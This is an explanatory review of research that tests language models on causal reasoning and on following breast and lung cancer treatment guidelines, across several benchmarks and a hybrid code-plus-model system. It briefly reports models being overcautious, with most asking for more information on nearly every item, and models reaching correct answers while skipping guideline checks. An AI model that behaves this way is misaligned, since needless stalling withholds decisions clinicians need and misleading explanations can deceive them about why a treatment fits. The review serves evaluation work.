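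The trained model's four inconsistency rates also fit the simple rule fairly well. The rule would give 0% for necessity, 3.8% for sufficiency, 3.8% for absent necessity and 22.1% for absent sufficiency. The model's rates were 1.5%, 2.1%, 3.0% and 19.9%, respectively.

This doesn't prove that the model learned that rule. About 43% of simulated patients have a tumour of at least 1 cm and aren't luminal A. If their tumours had been smaller than 1 cm, the roughly half with clear nodes would have had surgery. A model that always answered "no" for this group would be wrong for 22% of all patients, one that always answered "yes" would be wrong for 21%, and one that answered at random would be wrong for a percentage in between. We can't tell from the published averages which of these the model did. In each case, though, it failed to combine a changed tumour size with the state of the nodes, as the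 guideline requires.

Someone who followed the simple rule and looked only at the two receptor results would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than Phi-3 mini did before training, even though the model was given the full rules. Part of the reason could be that each question ended with an instruction to be as concise as possible, which discouraged the model from working through the rules in writing, as small models often need to do.

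### Training on other facts and treatments

If a model has learned how the rules work, training on one combination should help with others. Hüyük and colleagues tested this by training on different combinations and asking the same test questions as before. They expected the benefit to depend on how the training and test combinations were related:

- In the common-cause setting, the model trains on the same fact but the other treatment. It learns how tumour size affects therapy, and the test asks about surgery.
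- In the common-effect setting, it trains on a different fact and the same treatment.
- In the deductive setting, the fact in the test is a link in a chain. If A affects B and B affects C, the model trains on how A affects B and how A affects C, and the test asks how B affects C. The breast cancer version used four training combinations and 400 patients.

The table gives factual errors first and counterfactual errors second. The untrained model's rates were 24% and 29%.

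| Training | Common cause | Common effect | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, factual questions only | 49% / 39% | 3% / 21% | 2% / 20% |
| Supervised, both kinds of question | 26% / 38% | 1% / 20% | 1% / 22% |
| Preferences, factual questions only | 65% / 68% | 6% / 30% | 19% / 33% |
| Preferences, both kinds of question | 54% / 64% | 3% / 22% | 4% / 24% |
| Causal consistency | 80% / 73% | 2% / 23% | 5% / 25% |

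In the common-effect setting, the average error rate more than halved for four of the five methods, but that average includes the factual question the model trained on, "Will she undergo surgery?" Changing the fact alters only the counterfactual question, so only the counterfactual error rate tests transfer. No method got that rate below 20%, which is roughly the rate for a model that guesses for the 43% of patients described above and gets everyone else right.

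Counterfactual training had no clear advantage here, because anything the model had learned about reversing one fact didn't apply to another. Supervised training on both factual and counterfactual questions had cut counterfactual errors to 0.1% on the trained combination. When the training used a different fact, the error rate was 20%, compared with 21% after factual training alone. In the deductive setting, the rates were 22% and 20%, respectively.

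The common-cause results are stranger because some error rates were well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The model trained with causal consistency feedback got 80% of the factual questions wrong. An extra comparison, with preference training on factual questions about 200 patients, had an average error rate of 72.5% across both kinds of question. Error rates this high mean the model was systematically wrong.

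In the simplified guideline's equations, surgery and therapy are almost exact opposites, so the correct answers about them differ for 97% of patients. A model trained on therapy may have learned which patients get a "yes" and ignored which treatment the question named. It would then be wrong about surgery for 97% of patients on the factual question and roughly 85% on the counterfactual one. The observed error rates, 80% and 73%, are lower but follow the same pattern.

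Results from another problem support this explanation. Hüyük and colleagues ran the same experiments on a set of rules for identifying faults in power lines, where the answers to the training and test questions are less clearly opposite. After common-cause training, average error rates on this problem were between 21% and 25%, close to the untrained model's 22%. In their summary, which averages the two problems, causal consistency feedback doubles the untrained error rate in the common-cause setting, but nearly all of that increase comes from the breast cancer problem.

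Transfer worked best in an inductive setting, where the model trains on how A affects B and how B affects C, and is then tested on how A affects C. The breast cancer problem didn't include this setting. Hüyük and colleagues found this result in a puzzle about sweets at a party, and the model also improved on the power-line and school mathematics problems. For power lines, supervised training on both kinds of question cut average errors from 22% to 11%, but counterfactual errors only from 27% to 20%.

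The model therefore seems to have learned answers to the breast cancer questions rather than the rule behind them. The prompt states all the rules, so a person who understood "surgery if the tumour is small and the nodes are clear" could answer questions about size, nodes or therapy equally well. The trained model did well only where the test resembled its training. If a small model is adapted to one treatment decision, good results on that decision may hide worse results on a related one.

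### Whether 100 patients are enough

Under the equations, tumour size decides surgery for about 26 of every 100 patients, but far fewer have factual answers that reveal the rule. On average, only about four in a sample of 100 have a small tumour, clear nodes and a type other than luminal A, and these are the only patients for whom "surgery just for luminal A" gives the wrong factual answer. Another three have a small tumour and involved nodes. Failing to account for all seven adds very little to a model's training loss.

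Some kinds of patient may be missing from a sample altogether. About six in 1,000 patients have a luminal B tumour under 1 cm with involved nodes, so more than half of all samples of 100 contain none. These are among the few patients whose therapy depends on whether the nodes are involved.

Counterfactual questions partly fill this gap. Some are about what would have happened to a woman with a 3 cm tumour if it had been under 1 cm, and the correct answer is the one for a woman with a small tumour. Reversing the size for 100 patients adds about 43 questions about small tumours outside luminal A, and the answer to about 22 of them is "yes". Factual training included about seven such questions.

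Counterfactual training may have succeeded on the trained combination for either of two reasons. Questions about altered patients may teach the model something that factual questions don't, or the altered patients may supply examples that a random sample lacks. Doubling the number of randomly chosen patients doesn't show which explanation is right, because it adds only about seven more small tumours. A better test would be to train one model on factual questions about equal numbers of all sixteen kinds of patient and another on counterfactual questions, then compare them on the same combinations. If the first model did as well, the range of examples would explain the success, and developers could get the same benefit without counterfactual questions.

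The shortage of examples is worse with a real guideline, because cancer treatment involves many facts that matter only for a few unusual patients, whereas the simplified guideline has only four facts. Ordinary patient records would give a model many training examples of the usual plan but few of the exceptions.

### Later training studies

These results come from one small 2024 model, Phi-3 mini, which gave short answers. Larger models, models that write out their reasoning, and models trained with newer methods may behave differently, and later work has examined all three.

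Several members of the same team tested more models on questions with longer chains of cause and effect in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and others, 2025). According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), only OpenAI's o1 didn't get worse as the questions became more complex. OpenAI designed o1 to reason at length before answering, which fits the idea that brief answers held Phi-3 mini back.

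Training methods have also improved. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared five of them on a 14-billion-parameter model. A program generated random networks of ten variables, gave the variables real or invented names, and wrote questions about seven quantities, including the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The questions concern populations, and a typical one gives the probability of an outcome with and without some cause and asks for an effect to four decimal places.

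They tested the resulting models on part of CaLM, a benchmark of causal reasoning. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) introduced CaLM and used it to compare 28 models on 92 tasks. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 27% before any training and 51% after a short supervised warm-up. Further supervised training raised that to 70%. Direct preference optimisation, the method behind two of the three kinds of feedback in the breast cancer experiment, reached only 52%. The best method was GRPO, in which the model tries each question several times during training and learns from the attempts that end in a correct answer. It reached 93.5%. OpenAI's o3, without this training, scored 55%.

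The gap between 93.5% and 55% probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning. The benchmark accepts only exact matches, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 6%. On the basic task of estimating a treatment's average effect, it scored 0.4%, while the older Llama-3.3-70B scored 57%. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen3-235B failed to give answers in the expected form. The warm-up also raised the smaller model's score on the probability of necessity from 1% to 79%, which suggests that it mostly needed to learn what kind of answer to give.

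The training questions also came from a copy of the procedure that had produced the benchmark, so, as Clarke and colleagues object, the model may have learned patterns specific to that procedure. Chen and colleagues built extra tests to look for shortcuts. When another model had rephrased every question, GRPO and a similar method still averaged 86%, which is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised particular wordings. It might still be unable to apply what it had learned to a treatment guideline, and the common-cause results above are a reason to test this directly.

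### What general tests show about current models

Recent models do well on CLADDER, the best-known general test of formal causal reasoning. A program generates its yes-or-no questions from random causal networks, and each question includes a short story and usually some probabilities. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues tested models on 9,866 new questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. Both are several months older than the newest models.

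Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it and whether it contains the word "increase", and it scored 87%. Checking which of the first two probabilities is larger, for example, is enough to answer many questions about the average effect of a treatment. When they deleted the description of the causal network and the background conditions, which a formal solution needs, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In separate tests they kept that description but deleted the first probability, the second or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. The models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance.

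Small differences in wording affected GPT-5.2's accuracy more than they should have. It answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly only 8% of the time.

CLADDER has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on its questions. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLADDER questions and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion, which would be surprising if the gains came from better reasoning.

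Of CLADDER's ten question types, the breast cancer questions most resemble the deterministic counterfactuals, in which fixed rules settle what would have happened. The random forest scored 49% on these, no better than chance, so the simple clues don't explain success on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72% without reasoning and 93% with it, and GPT-5.5 went from 70% to 94%. Earlier exposure to CLADDER may account for part of these scores, but it would help a model in both modes. The large gain from reasoning suggests that working through the rules accounts for much of the success. A current model that reasons before answering would therefore probably do far better on the simplified guideline than Phi-3 mini did.

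Results on a second test, CounterBench, suggest the opposite. Its counterfactual questions use abstract names instead of everyday ones, and every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 49% and 52%. They take this as evidence that skill on CLADDER doesn't generalise. But the difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain why models of such different ability all scored around chance. The cause could be the one-word answers they had to give or how they interpreted the questions. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79% on CounterBench, so that test has exploitable patterns too.

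Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a question generator private or, failing that, comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same public data. This comparison would be easy to make for the breast cancer problem, where the rule "surgery for luminal A only" gets 96% of the factual questions right without using tumour size or nodes. A high factual score on that problem is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed the guideline.

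## Tests built from full cancer guidelines

The simplified guideline has only sixteen kinds of patient, and the question states its rules. A real cancer guideline has many pages of branching charts, and a language model may have to find the relevant facts in a long medical record before it can use any of them. It can go wrong in four ways. The woman with a 0.8 cm HER2-positive tumour and clear nodes, for example, should have surgery first, then paclitaxel and trastuzumab. A model could get her plan wrong by:

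- misreading the record, for example by taking a swollen but benign node for an involved one
- not knowing the rule, because it never learned the size cut-offs for HER2-positive tumours
- misapplying the rule, by placing her in the row for tumours over 2 cm with the table in front of it
- choosing the wrong rule, such as the one for cancer that has already spread to other organs.

Several of these errors lead to the same wrong plan, so scoring only the final answer doesn't show which error the model made. Researchers can tell these errors apart by giving the model the rule, the facts or both, and checking which mistakes disappear.

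### From a decision tree to a question

NCCN presents much of its guidance as decision trees. Each branching point depends on a fact about the patient, and each end point is a next step. A path from the top of a tree to an end point therefore describes a kind of patient and gives the correct next step for that patient.

Li and colleagues built the 7,747 questions of MedGUIDE from guideline decision trees. Two medical experts chose 17 common cancers, including breast cancer, and the team kept 55 trees that had no loops or ambiguous end points. GPT-4o listed every path through the trees, people checked the list, and 14 language models wrote patient descriptions to fit the paths. The answer options for each question are all the end points of its tree, so the wrong options are treatments the guideline recommends for other patients with the same disease.

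This produced 16,000 questions, of which the team kept about half. Six annotators scored 500 questions for clinical quality, and a language model trained on their scores rated the other 15,500. The paper lists the annotators as a third-year medical student and five students or researchers in biology and population health, though it calls them medical experts.

Both of the paper's worked examples give away the answer. One describes a man with leukaemia, says that "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide", and then asks which treatment he should have next. The correct option is arsenic trioxide. The other describes a boy with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, and asks whether to consider irradiating his lungs. The correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1 still chose a different answer. If many questions contain such hints, MedGUIDE scores overstate how well models know the guidelines.

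### Scores with and without the tree

GPT-4.1 had the highest score of the 25 models, at 64.4%. Medical models did worse than general ones, perhaps because most were built on older general models. Li and colleagues then added the relevant decision tree to the prompt and tested 17 models again.

| Model | Question only | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% |
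| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 66.7% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 25.3% | 49.0% |

The patient descriptions were the same with and without the tree, so the gain mostly reflects rules that the models hadn't known. o4-mini gained about 18 points. It still got 22% of questions wrong when given the tree, because of misreading, misapplying the tree, or flaws in the questions.

In this test, a small classifier picked the right tree for 98% of patients, which isn't surprising when the description names the cancer. Training models on the 55 trees, without showing them the tree at test time, helped most of them very little. Giving a model the current guideline therefore looks more promising than relying on its memory, and a guideline is also easier to update than what a model has memorised.

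### Real records and disagreeing oncologists

MedGUIDE's patients are short descriptions that a language model wrote to fit a rule. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used the real records of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. The notes averaged about 55,000 characters per patient. Thirteen oncologists traced the patients through the NCCN tree and recorded every step, which took an average of 46.5 minutes per patient. The patients followed 82 different paths to 48 treatments.

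o3 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort did best, each matching the oncologist's final treatment for 36% of patients. Llama-3.3-70B matched it for 11%. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5's score, which was 32% with minimal effort and 34% with high effort (standard error about 4 points). On a second measure, which gives credit for correct steps along the path, the best score was 48%.

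These scores are much lower than those on MedGUIDE, but long records may not be the only reason. The models also had to produce a path without a short list of options, and the answer key is less certain. Two oncologists separately traced guideline paths for 11 of the patients and agreed on the treatment for 7 (64%). With so few patients, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. A model as good as a second oncologist might therefore score well below 100%, and some answers marked wrong may be ones another oncologist would have given.

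Unell and colleagues also tested whether artificial patients could replace this expensive annotation. They generated patients in two ways, and both sets produced nearly the same ranking of models as the real records (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90). But the models' scores typically differed from their scores on real records by 11 points with one method and 43 with the other. MedGUIDE also uses artificial patients, so its ranking of models is probably more reliable than its percentages.

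Disagreement among answers gives some warning of mistakes. Unell and colleagues ran each model several times on the same patient and trained a classifier on how often the answers agreed, within a model and between models. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, the classifier would on average rate the correct one as more trustworthy about 80% of the time. Including Llama-3.3-70B raises that average somewhat, because the model was wrong so often that its mistakes were easy to predict.

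### Right answers by the wrong path

A model can choose the correct treatment despite faulty reasoning. For example, if a guideline recommends drugs before surgery for either a 3 cm tumour or involved nodes, a model that overlooks the nodes in a patient with both will still get the treatment right. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the steps as well as the answer. Its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, draws on 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines for cancer and other conditions. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree and wrote a patient case for each of the 42,353 paths through the trees. Sixteen models then answered 7,458 of these cases with the full text of the guideline in the prompt.

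Another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored how well each of the model's steps matched each step of the correct path. A program then lined up the two sequences without changing their order and averaged the mismatches:

```
path cost = average of (1 − match score) over all aligned pairs of steps
```

Suppose the correct path checks receptor status, then size, then nodes, and the model checks only receptor status and nodes. Two steps match perfectly and the size step has no match, so the mismatch score is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 33%. When two people chose the better path in each pair, they agreed with this measure 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

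GPT-5.4 had the lowest path cost, at 28%, but gave the correct final answer for only 63% of cases. Qwen3-235B had the most correct answers, 76%, with a path cost of 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both measures, with 75% correct and a path cost of 32%. A model can therefore reach many correct answers while skipping or reordering the guideline's checks. A clinician who reads its explanation could then be misled about why the patient qualifies for a treatment.

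All the models did much worse when they had to ask for the patient's facts one question at a time, with accuracy falling by an average of 40.5 percentage points. Some of the drop came from models that didn't keep to the required format, such as GPT-5.4, which completed only 75% of the conversations. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%, and its accuracy still fell from 75% to 45%. A model that can follow a guideline when someone has already selected the relevant facts may still fail to ask for them itself.

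### The items that no model solved

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, draw the most pessimistic conclusion from a benchmark of this kind. They tested nine models on the 2,005 items of their Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, and all nine failed the same 42.1% of items. They argue that larger models or more training data are unlikely to remove this shared limit, and that AI systems should learn to recognise such cases and pass them to a doctor.

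The headline figure of 42.1% combines two very different tests. In 419 items, the model had to recommend drugs for a colorectal cancer patient described in a published case report, and the correct answer was whatever that patient's doctors had given. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so the treatment often wasn't the standard one. For 66% of these items, no model gave the correct answer, which mainly means that none reproduced an unusual decision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the two tests separately.

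The other 1,586 items come from NCCN guidelines, and 35.7% of them were not solved by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 37.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, 15.8%. Scores varied greatly with the kind of decision. The table leaves out three items of a rare kind.

| What the model has to do | Items | Solved by no model | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between options the guideline permits | 920 | 21.7% | 49.7% |
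| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 47.4% | 24.1% |
| Ask for evidence to settle which pathway applies | 69 | 34.8% | 44.8% |
| Move to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77.2% | 14.0% |
| Choose the right pathway at the start | 110 | 64.5% | 19.1% |

The models did worst when they had to choose the right pathway or section. For example, if a woman with breast cancer develops brain metastases, the model should turn to the section on brain metastases rather than keep choosing between breast cancer drugs. All nine items that every model got completely wrong required choosing a pathway or section. However, Zhang and colleagues classify six of the nine as having an ambiguous destination.

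Excessive caution may explain part of this weakness. Seven of the models asked for more information on at least 91% of items. About 16% of the guideline items required the model to proceed or move to another pathway, so these seven were bound to fail many of them, whatever they knew about the guideline. GPT-5.5, one of the two more decisive models, was the best at both kinds of pathway choice. (Decisive models also made more unsafe commitments, which a later section covers.)

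The scoring may also exaggerate the number of unsolved items. A program that used no language model compared the wording of each answer with the guideline's. When the correct response was to proceed, the program looked for at least 35% overlap between the words of the model's next step and the guideline's, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks. Of the 845 items that no model solved, all nine models got a verdict of "partial" on 481. Zhang and colleagues argue that these answers were poor, citing an average content score of 0.09 out of 1 across the unsolved items, but the same program produced that score.

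Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts, which they could see before giving their own, and agreed with 93% of them. The paper credits two of its three lead authors with this clinical review. The oncologists disagreed with the program only about whether answers were partly or fully correct. One would have raised about 9% of the "partial" verdicts to "correct", and the other about 3%.

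Even small error rates like these matter, because an item counts as solved if any of the nine models answers it correctly. If 9% of "partial" verdicts should have been "correct" and these errors fell at random, 57% of the 481 items would have at least one correct answer. At 3%, the figure would be about 24%. If the errors fell on the same items for every model, only 9% or 3% of the items would become solved. The reviewers would also have lowered some "correct" verdicts, which could raise the share of unsolved items, but the true share could still be well below 35.7%. The review is too small to settle it.

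The answer key for the guideline items looks more reliable. Two other oncologists checked 80 of the unsolved items, and both judged the official answer wrong for only two. Just three of the 80 were colorectal cases, so this check provides little evidence about that part of the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models sometimes named the right next step in their reasoning but didn't commit to it. This happened on 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and on up to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. They call this a failure of decision rather than of knowledge, but a model that lists three regimens will often include the right one without knowing that it is right. The pattern was also common where the guideline permitted several regimens and the model asked for more information. Elsewhere, they say a model should ask for more information before making this kind of choice, so some of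 these models may have been right not to commit.

The benchmark gives fairly good evidence that these nine models were poor at choosing between pathways, but not that this limit is permanent. All nine came out by April 2026, before the current generation, and each gave one answer per item. The study didn't vary model size or training data while holding everything else constant, so it can't rule out that changing either would help. MedGUIDE also suggests that putting the relevant part of the guideline in the prompt is a simpler remedy to try first.

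### Leaving the rule to ordinary code

If a guideline's rules are explicit, a language model doesn't have to apply them at all. Programmers have written medical guidelines as executable code since at least the 1990s, but such programs need their inputs as structured data, and doctors write notes in ordinary language. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, combine the two approaches in a system called MedDEx, which works in three steps:

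1. A language model reads the record and fills in a fixed list of facts, choosing each value from a set of permitted ones.
2. Ordinary code works out anything that follows from those facts, such as the cancer's stage, and follows the guideline's tree to a decision.
3. The language model writes the treatment plan, using only the part of the guideline that the code selected.

GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code. The researchers checked it against the guidelines and made no changes after testing began. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and a doctor who disagrees with a plan can see whether the error is in the facts, the rule or the writing.

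Lu and colleagues compared this system with the same language model working alone and with several more elaborate systems, in which models debate, look up passages or criticise their own answers. All had the same guideline material. The table shows scores for the final answer.

| Model and method | MEGA-CDP | MedGUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B in MedDEx | 96.3% | 69.7% |
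| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 74.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B in MedDEx | 92.2% | 69.3% |

(The MEGA-CDP figures aren't comparable with the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report, because Lu and colleagues convert graded judgements to a scale from 0 to 100.)

The large gain on MEGA-CDP shows that Qwen3-8B made many mistakes in applying rules, even though it could read the facts. But the test favored the code, because Lu and colleagues compiled it from the decision trees released with the benchmark, which were also the source of the patients and correct answers. Given the right facts, the code was very unlikely to give a wrong answer. A hospital would have to write its own code from the guideline, and that code might contain errors or disagree with an oncologist's interpretation.

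On MedGUIDE, the code also followed the benchmark's own trees, but about 30% of answers were wrong. Lu and colleagues explain that the code often left several options open, so the language model had to choose among them. Code can't narrow a case to one option if the description leaves out a fact the tree needs.

Extra discussion between models didn't help much. MedAgents, a system in which several copies of the model play different specialists, scored 69.4% on MedGUIDE with Qwen3-8B. It needed about 21 model calls per question, compared with two for MedDEx. On MEGA-CDP, MedAgents scored 77.2%, lower than the single model.

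### Turning tumour size and nodes into a stage

Lu and colleagues also tested MedDEx on LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, each with the treatment plan the patient's doctor wrote. The first task is to stage the cancer, which combines a T category for the tumour's size and local growth, an N category for spread to the lymph nodes and an M category for distant spread. An answer counts as correct only if all three categories are right.

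With a simple prompt, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B found the exact stage for only 0.1% to 3.4% of patients. In MedDEx, the model extracts findings such as the tumour's size, the affected nodes and any growth into the chest wall, and code applies the staging rules. This raised accuracy to between 18.2% and 31.9%. The next table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the English records when the model worked out the stage within MedDEx and when the code did.

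| Correct category | Model works out the stage | Code works out the stage |
|---|---|---|
| T (size and local growth) | 27.1% | 52.5% |
| N (nodes) | 36.5% | 70.8% |
| M (distant spread) | 44.2% | 67.4% |
| All three | 8.1% | 26.9% |

Using code to apply the staging rules nearly doubled the accuracy for tumour size and nodes, so the model had often misapplied those rules to findings it had already extracted. Most of the remaining errors probably come from misreading the record, since the code applies the same published rules every time. One patient had a 1.8 cm tumour and cancer in one of two nodes near the lung. MedDEx staged him correctly, but an earlier system called LCAgent missed the cancerous node.

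When the model determined the stage instead of the code, agreement with the doctors' final plans fell by only 1.3 points. This is probably because Lu and colleagues sort patients into just nine treatment scenarios, and most differences in stage don't move a patient from one to another. For example, in patients without distant spread who haven't yet had surgery, confusing T1 with T2 never changes the scenario, but missing cancer in the nodes between the lungs (N2) can. Stage accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the plan is wrong.

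Starting from the record, MedDEx scored between 42% and 60% for agreement with the doctors' plans, depending on the model and language. The doctors may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error by the system.

### Choosing the scenario from the same facts

In the most informative experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the same facts and the correct stage to a language model and the code, and had each choose one of the nine scenarios. Any wrong choice by the model therefore could not have come from misreading the record.

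| Who chooses, and with what help | All patients | Patients with distant spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model, with the rules for each scenario | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| Model, with the rules and written reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Model, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Code | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Giving the model the rules raised its score by 21 points, and having code apply them raised it by another 20. The first gain is roughly what the model lost by not knowing the rules, and the second is roughly what it lost by misapplying them. Choosing the wrong rule can be an example of either failure, because a guideline also has rules about which of its sections applies, and a model can fail to know or apply those.

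The model that reasoned in writing matched the code at finding the right broad group of scenarios, both at 94.2%. It did worse than the code on finer distinctions within a group, such as whether a patient with distant spread is starting treatment or has cancer that has grown despite it. The "correct" scenario is only an estimate, because a program inferred it from keywords in the doctor's plan.

These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write the rules as code but didn't test whether these models could apply the same rules directly. The stronger models might make few of the small models' mistakes. Code would still give the same answer every time and cost almost nothing to run, but its accuracy advantage over the stronger models could be much smaller.

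### Which comparisons separate the four errors

Only some of these designs reveal why a model went wrong.

| Comparison | Error it measures |
|---|---|
| MedGUIDE questions with and without the tree | Not knowing the rule |
| MEGA-CDP answers by a model alone and by MedDEx | Misapplying the rule |
| LungCURE stages worked out by code, compared with the correct stage | Misreading the record |
| LungCURE scenarios chosen from identical facts | Choosing the wrong rule |

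CancerGUIDE has the most realistic records, but a wrong treatment there could come from any of the four errors. The recorded paths show where the model first departed from the oncologist's path, but not whether it misread a fact or misapplied a rule there. The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark identifies the items that require a choice of pathway, but it doesn't show whether a model that chose wrongly would have chosen correctly if given the guideline.

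No study makes all four comparisons on the same patients, and the published MedGUIDE scores pool breast cancer with 16 other cancers. For breast cancer, researchers could give a model each patient's full record or a checked list of her receptor status, tumour size and nodes, with and without the guideline. Code could then apply the guideline to the checked facts. If the model failed only with the full record, it would need to extract facts better. If it still failed with both the checked facts and the guideline, having code apply the guideline would be the more promising remedy.

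## Experiments that change one fact about the patient or the evidence

Researchers also test which facts a model uses by writing two patient descriptions that differ in a single fact, giving both to the model and comparing the answers. The guideline benchmarks instead use the same patient and vary how much help the model gets.

### Two ways to fail

An experiment can describe the woman with the 0.8 cm HER2-positive tumour twice, once with clear nodes and once with involved nodes. A model that answers "surgery first" both times has failed to react to a deciding fact, because drug treatment should come before surgery when the nodes are involved.

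In another pair of descriptions, the patient is a teacher in the first and an accountant in the second. The recommended treatment should be the same for both. If a model recommends surgery first for the teacher but drugs first for the accountant, an irrelevant fact has changed its recommendation.

A good test includes pairs in which the changed fact should change the treatment and pairs in which it should not. With only one kind, a model could do well by recommending surgery first for everyone or by changing its plan whenever the text changes. When the treatment should change, the new answer also has to be correct. Inconsistency rates account for this, but several of the studies below report only the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes.

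### How many answers change anyway

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured flip rates on 919 exam questions about diagnosis, chosen so that the patient's gender shouldn't matter. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the 14.9% may not reflect gender bias.

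Swapping "he" for "she" changes both a fact and the wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, therefore needs to be compared with the flip rate for paraphrases that change only the wording. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the patient description, and 14% when they reworded 60%.

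These experiments need to compare each edit with a paraphrase, as well as repeat the same question to measure the model's random variation. In a set of 24 comparisons, 14 edits had more effect than random variation, but 12 of those 14 had no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

Large effects are easy to see above the paraphrasing baseline. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, while paraphrasing changed almost none. On the diagnosis questions, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed slightly more answers after a gender swap (7.4%) than after paraphrasing (6.0%), a statistically significant difference. Small effects are easier to miss, partly because rewording a clinical description can accidentally change its meaning and so raise the baseline.

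A diagnosis that depends on wording is as bad for a patient as one that depends on gender, but the baseline matters because the two problems need different fixes. A developer who sees only the 14.9% might try to remove a gender bias when the model's actual problem is that any rewording can change its answer.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with physicians instead. GPT-4o rewrote patient descriptions to change the patient's gender or make the tone more emotional or hesitant. Physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor or needed a test or referral. Where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewriting, their average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

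The physicians' answers appear stable partly because the analysis left out every case in which their majority had changed its mind. The comparison also can't show whether changes to gender and tone matter more than other rewording. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of a paraphrase. Both studies included some patients with cancer, but the decisions were about triage, not treatment selection.

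The same problem affects Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six models changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). There was no paraphrase baseline, and the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case. One question introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman. (The rates listed for the six models average 36%, so they must count something different from the overall 20.3%.)

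### From 0.9 cm to 1.1 cm

Under the simplified guideline, a patient with triple-negative breast cancer and clear nodes has surgery if her tumour measures 0.9 cm and therapy if it measures 1.1 cm. Testing whether a model uses a threshold between these sizes takes more than one edit.

| Edit | Should the answer change? | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 cm to 1.1 cm, triple-negative | Yes | The model used the size, or reacted to the wording |
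| 0.9 cm to 0.8 cm, triple-negative | No | It reacts to any new number |
| "0.9 cm" to "9 mm", triple-negative | No | It reacts to the wording |
| 0.9 cm to 1.1 cm, luminal A | No | It applies the threshold to the wrong tumour type |

Suppose a model changes its answer for 30% of patients after the first edit and for 14% when "0.9 cm" is reworded as "9 mm". Tumour size then explains roughly 16 of the 30 percentage points, since the other 14 could come from rewording alone. Every answer should have changed after the first edit, so the model still failed for 70% of patients, whatever the effect of rewording.

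Rewriting the whole case would be an unfair baseline because the first edit changes only two digits. The second row more closely resembles another check by Yang and colleagues, who made patients one year older and asked about their sex. This changed no more answers than a paraphrase did.

The model's probability for "surgery" might also fall, say from 95% to 85%, while its answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing these probabilities, which detects much smaller effects than counting changed answers. However, the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

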